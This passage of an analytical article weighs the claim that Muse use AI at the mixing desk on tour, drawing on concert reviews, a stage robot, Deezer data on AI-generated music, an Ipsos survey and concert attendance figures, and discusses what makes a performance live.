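| Compressor or level rider | The loudness of the sound | Yes | The engineer, by setting a threshold or target |
| Mixing system trained on finished mixes | What the system recognises in the sound | Yes | The system, within the engineer's limits |

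Mendelson's description would fit any of these. Many digital desks have motorised faders that move by themselves when a cue triggers them, which can look as if an unseen engineer is at the controls. The words "on certain songs" are slight evidence for cues, because an engineer who trusted a system to follow the singer would probably leave it on for the whole concert.

Carolan's account of the tour, which ETNow published on 4 December, doesn't settle the matter. It is about the transform.engine, a Fourier Audio device he has used with Muse since 2023. The device runs plug-ins, programs that do the work of studio hardware such as compressors and tape recorders. It keeps groups of plug-ins separate, so a crash in one group doesn't silence the others.

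Carolan also built a small version of Muse's stadium system inside the device for club shows. He can use the same show file, which stores the settings for a concert, with either version. Muse's sound therefore depends a good deal on decisions he made before the audience arrived. He still uses plenty of analogue equipment.

Carolan doesn't mention AI. The article reads like publicity for Fourier Audio, and in 2026 a company whose product used AI to mix an arena show would very likely have mentioned it, so the transform.engine is probably not the system in Mendelson's story. Carolan could still be using another company's AI, which Fourier Audio would have had no reason to advertise.

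### The robot at front of house

Several reviewers noticed a robot near the sound desk. Modica (2026), in *Muse, a Milano il rock è un kolossal fantascientifico*, places it at the mixing console in Milan. The Dutch critic Atze de Vrieze, in 3voor12's *Muse in Ziggo Dome* (2026), describes it waving cheerfully from behind the desk in Amsterdam and playing the drill instructor in "Psycho".

Pezzetta (2026) reports in *Muse: Lost in Space in Berlin* that the robot sang in Berlin. She noticed it in "Kill or Be Killed" and again around "JFK", and called it the artificial intelligence. Jolley (2026), in *Muse live in London review*, found it "unnervingly humanlike" and placed it at the lighting desk, which often stands beside the sound desk. De Vrieze, Pezzetta and Jolley all describe the robot as a performer, and none mentions it moving a fader.

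The performance need not involve AI. "Drill Sergeant", which comes just before "Psycho" in the Amsterdam setlist, and "JFK" are spoken tracks from Muse's 2015 album *Drones*. The robot could move its mouth to these recordings, which are more than ten years old.

Bellamy has a business connection with robots like this. In December 2024 Robotics and Automation News (2024) reported that he would become a board observer at Engineered Arts, which makes humanoid robots for entertainment. He is a partner in Helium-3 Ventures, the investment firm that led the company's $10 million funding round. De Vrieze, Pezzetta and Jolley don't name the maker of the robot on tour. It could be Engineered Arts, though the company is known for robots that hold conversations, which is a different skill from mixing a rock band.

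A short news item could easily misdescribe a robot that stands at the sound desk and comes to life on certain songs as an AI system that operates the desk on those songs. Muse may also really have connected some faders to the robot as part of the act, or the band may use ordinary mixing software with no robot involved. The only evidence that AI mixes any of Muse's sound is still one unattributed sentence in Mendelson's story.

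### Whether listeners want people

Bellamy's prediction about audiences is easier to check, at least in part. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically because someone had used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine streams of AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

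These figures are weak evidence that people avoid AI music, because Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations and few listeners come across them by chance. The comparison is also uneven, since the uploads are all new while the streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. Most new tracks by unknown human musicians get very few plays too. It would be better to compare AI tracks with human tracks that arrived on the same day and got the same promotion. The number of users who switch on Deezer's new filter would also be informative, since they are making a choice.

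A survey published by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos in November 2025 suggests that most listeners can't rely on their ears to identify AI-generated music. In the survey, 9,000 people in eight countries each heard three tracks and judged which were fully AI-generated. The companies reported that 97% failed. This doesn't mean that 97% of people can never hear any difference, because if passing meant getting all three right, someone tossing a coin would have passed only one time in eight.

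In the same survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 52% were uncomfortable about being unable to tell it from human-made music. Deezer sells itself partly on labelling AI music, so it stood to benefit from that answer. Even so, the survey supports Bellamy's view that people can no longer be sure what is real on a recording fairly well. It gives less support to his prediction about concerts, because people who want AI songs labelled may be happy to listen to human recordings at home.

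Concert attendance has grown. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, counted 98 million people at its events in 2019, 121 million in 2022, 145 million in 2023 and 151 million in 2024. Attendance rose by about 20% in 2023, before most people had heard of the music generators Suno and Udio, but by only 4% in 2024, when those services became popular. The end of the pandemic explains much of the earlier rise, and later figures could look different. So far, though, there is no sign in these figures that AI is sending people to concerts, as Bellamy's explanation would have it.

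A full arena is a poor measure of how much people want to see musicians, because ticket sales don't show why people came. Muse's concerts are a good example. In Louder's *We're trying to build a spaceship*, Bellamy says that the band's new stage set includes a spaceship costing more than a luxury home in London. The audience in Berlin paid around 150 euros and, as Pezzetta describes, also got lasers, red confetti and wristbands that lit up in time with the songs. Presumably some people bought tickets for Bellamy's guitar playing, some for the spaceship, and most for both.

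Researchers could separate those reasons by asking people what they would pay for different versions of the same imaginary Muse concert, all with the spaceship. In one version, a technician has chosen the guitar tones. In another, AI has chosen them, and in a third, Bellamy mimes to an AI-generated guitar part. If people offered less only for the third, they would be paying for someone to play the notes and wouldn't mind much who or what chose the tones. People might not actually pay what they say they would, but their answers would be more direct evidence about Bellamy's prediction than streaming or attendance figures are.

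### Notes, tone and mix

Bellamy predicted a demand for "real musicians playing". He would still be playing the guitar he described, so wanting it doesn't contradict his prediction. The anonymous source could reply that fans expect more than notes played by a person, and that letting AI choose the tone or mix would make the concert less authentic. Muse's current shows are a useful test of that reply, because much of what the audience hears is already not strictly live.

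The guitar tone is one example, since Bellamy plays through an amp modeller. When he and Wolstenholme switched to modellers for the previous tour, Carolan told Mix that the sounds were slightly different and better, even in the old songs. So when Bellamy plays "Plug In Baby", he plays the notes live, but the tone is largely a copy that other people prepared in advance. If he had found a tone by asking an AI in rehearsal and his crew had stored it, the audience would still hear a stored tone.

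Other parts of the show are less live. When Muse first played "Hush" on stage, in London in November, Ellie Goulding sang her part in a prerecorded video, according to Jolley. Jolley still gave the concert four stars out of five.

University of York's *New tech could change the nature of live music shows, study shows* (2026) describes a trial in which the singer Marnie Glum and her band performed together in real time from different places. Most people would probably find that closer to a live performance than Goulding's video, because a singer can respond to a distant band but not to a recording.

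One practical test of whether a performance is live is whether the audience can hear the player's mistakes. If Bellamy fumbles the solo in "Hysteria", the audience will hear it even if an AI chose the distortion or raised the guitar fader by 3 decibels. But if the system detected the wrong note and replaced it with a recording of the right one, people who had paid to hear Bellamy play could reasonably complain.

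Nothing in Mendelson's description suggests that Muse's system does this. Carolan already adjusts controls and levels, and few people in the crowd could say which of his moves he makes by hand. The stronger complaint concerns Bellamy's claim that live music is the only thing "we know is real". A person in row 40 can see that he is playing, but can't tell how much of the sound comes from his fingers, a stored setting, a backing track or an AI. *Very chaotic, not at all good* (Powers, 2026) calls "Is it real?" the most pressing question in music this year, and one that seems almost impossible to answer properly. People can answer it better at a concert than from a stream, but not completely. If Muse do use AI at the desk, they could help by explaining what it controls.

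The anonymous source also missed a more striking contrast. In June Bellamy said young listeners were looking for raw, chaotic music, but in November he was touring with a show that Pezzetta found timed to the last detail, with flawless sound. She enjoyed much of it, but thought the band nearly disappeared among the screens and lights. She had preferred Muse's 2022 concert at the Admiralspalast in Berlin, which had no spaceship or robot. She wrote that the band hadn't played any better there, but the music had more room.
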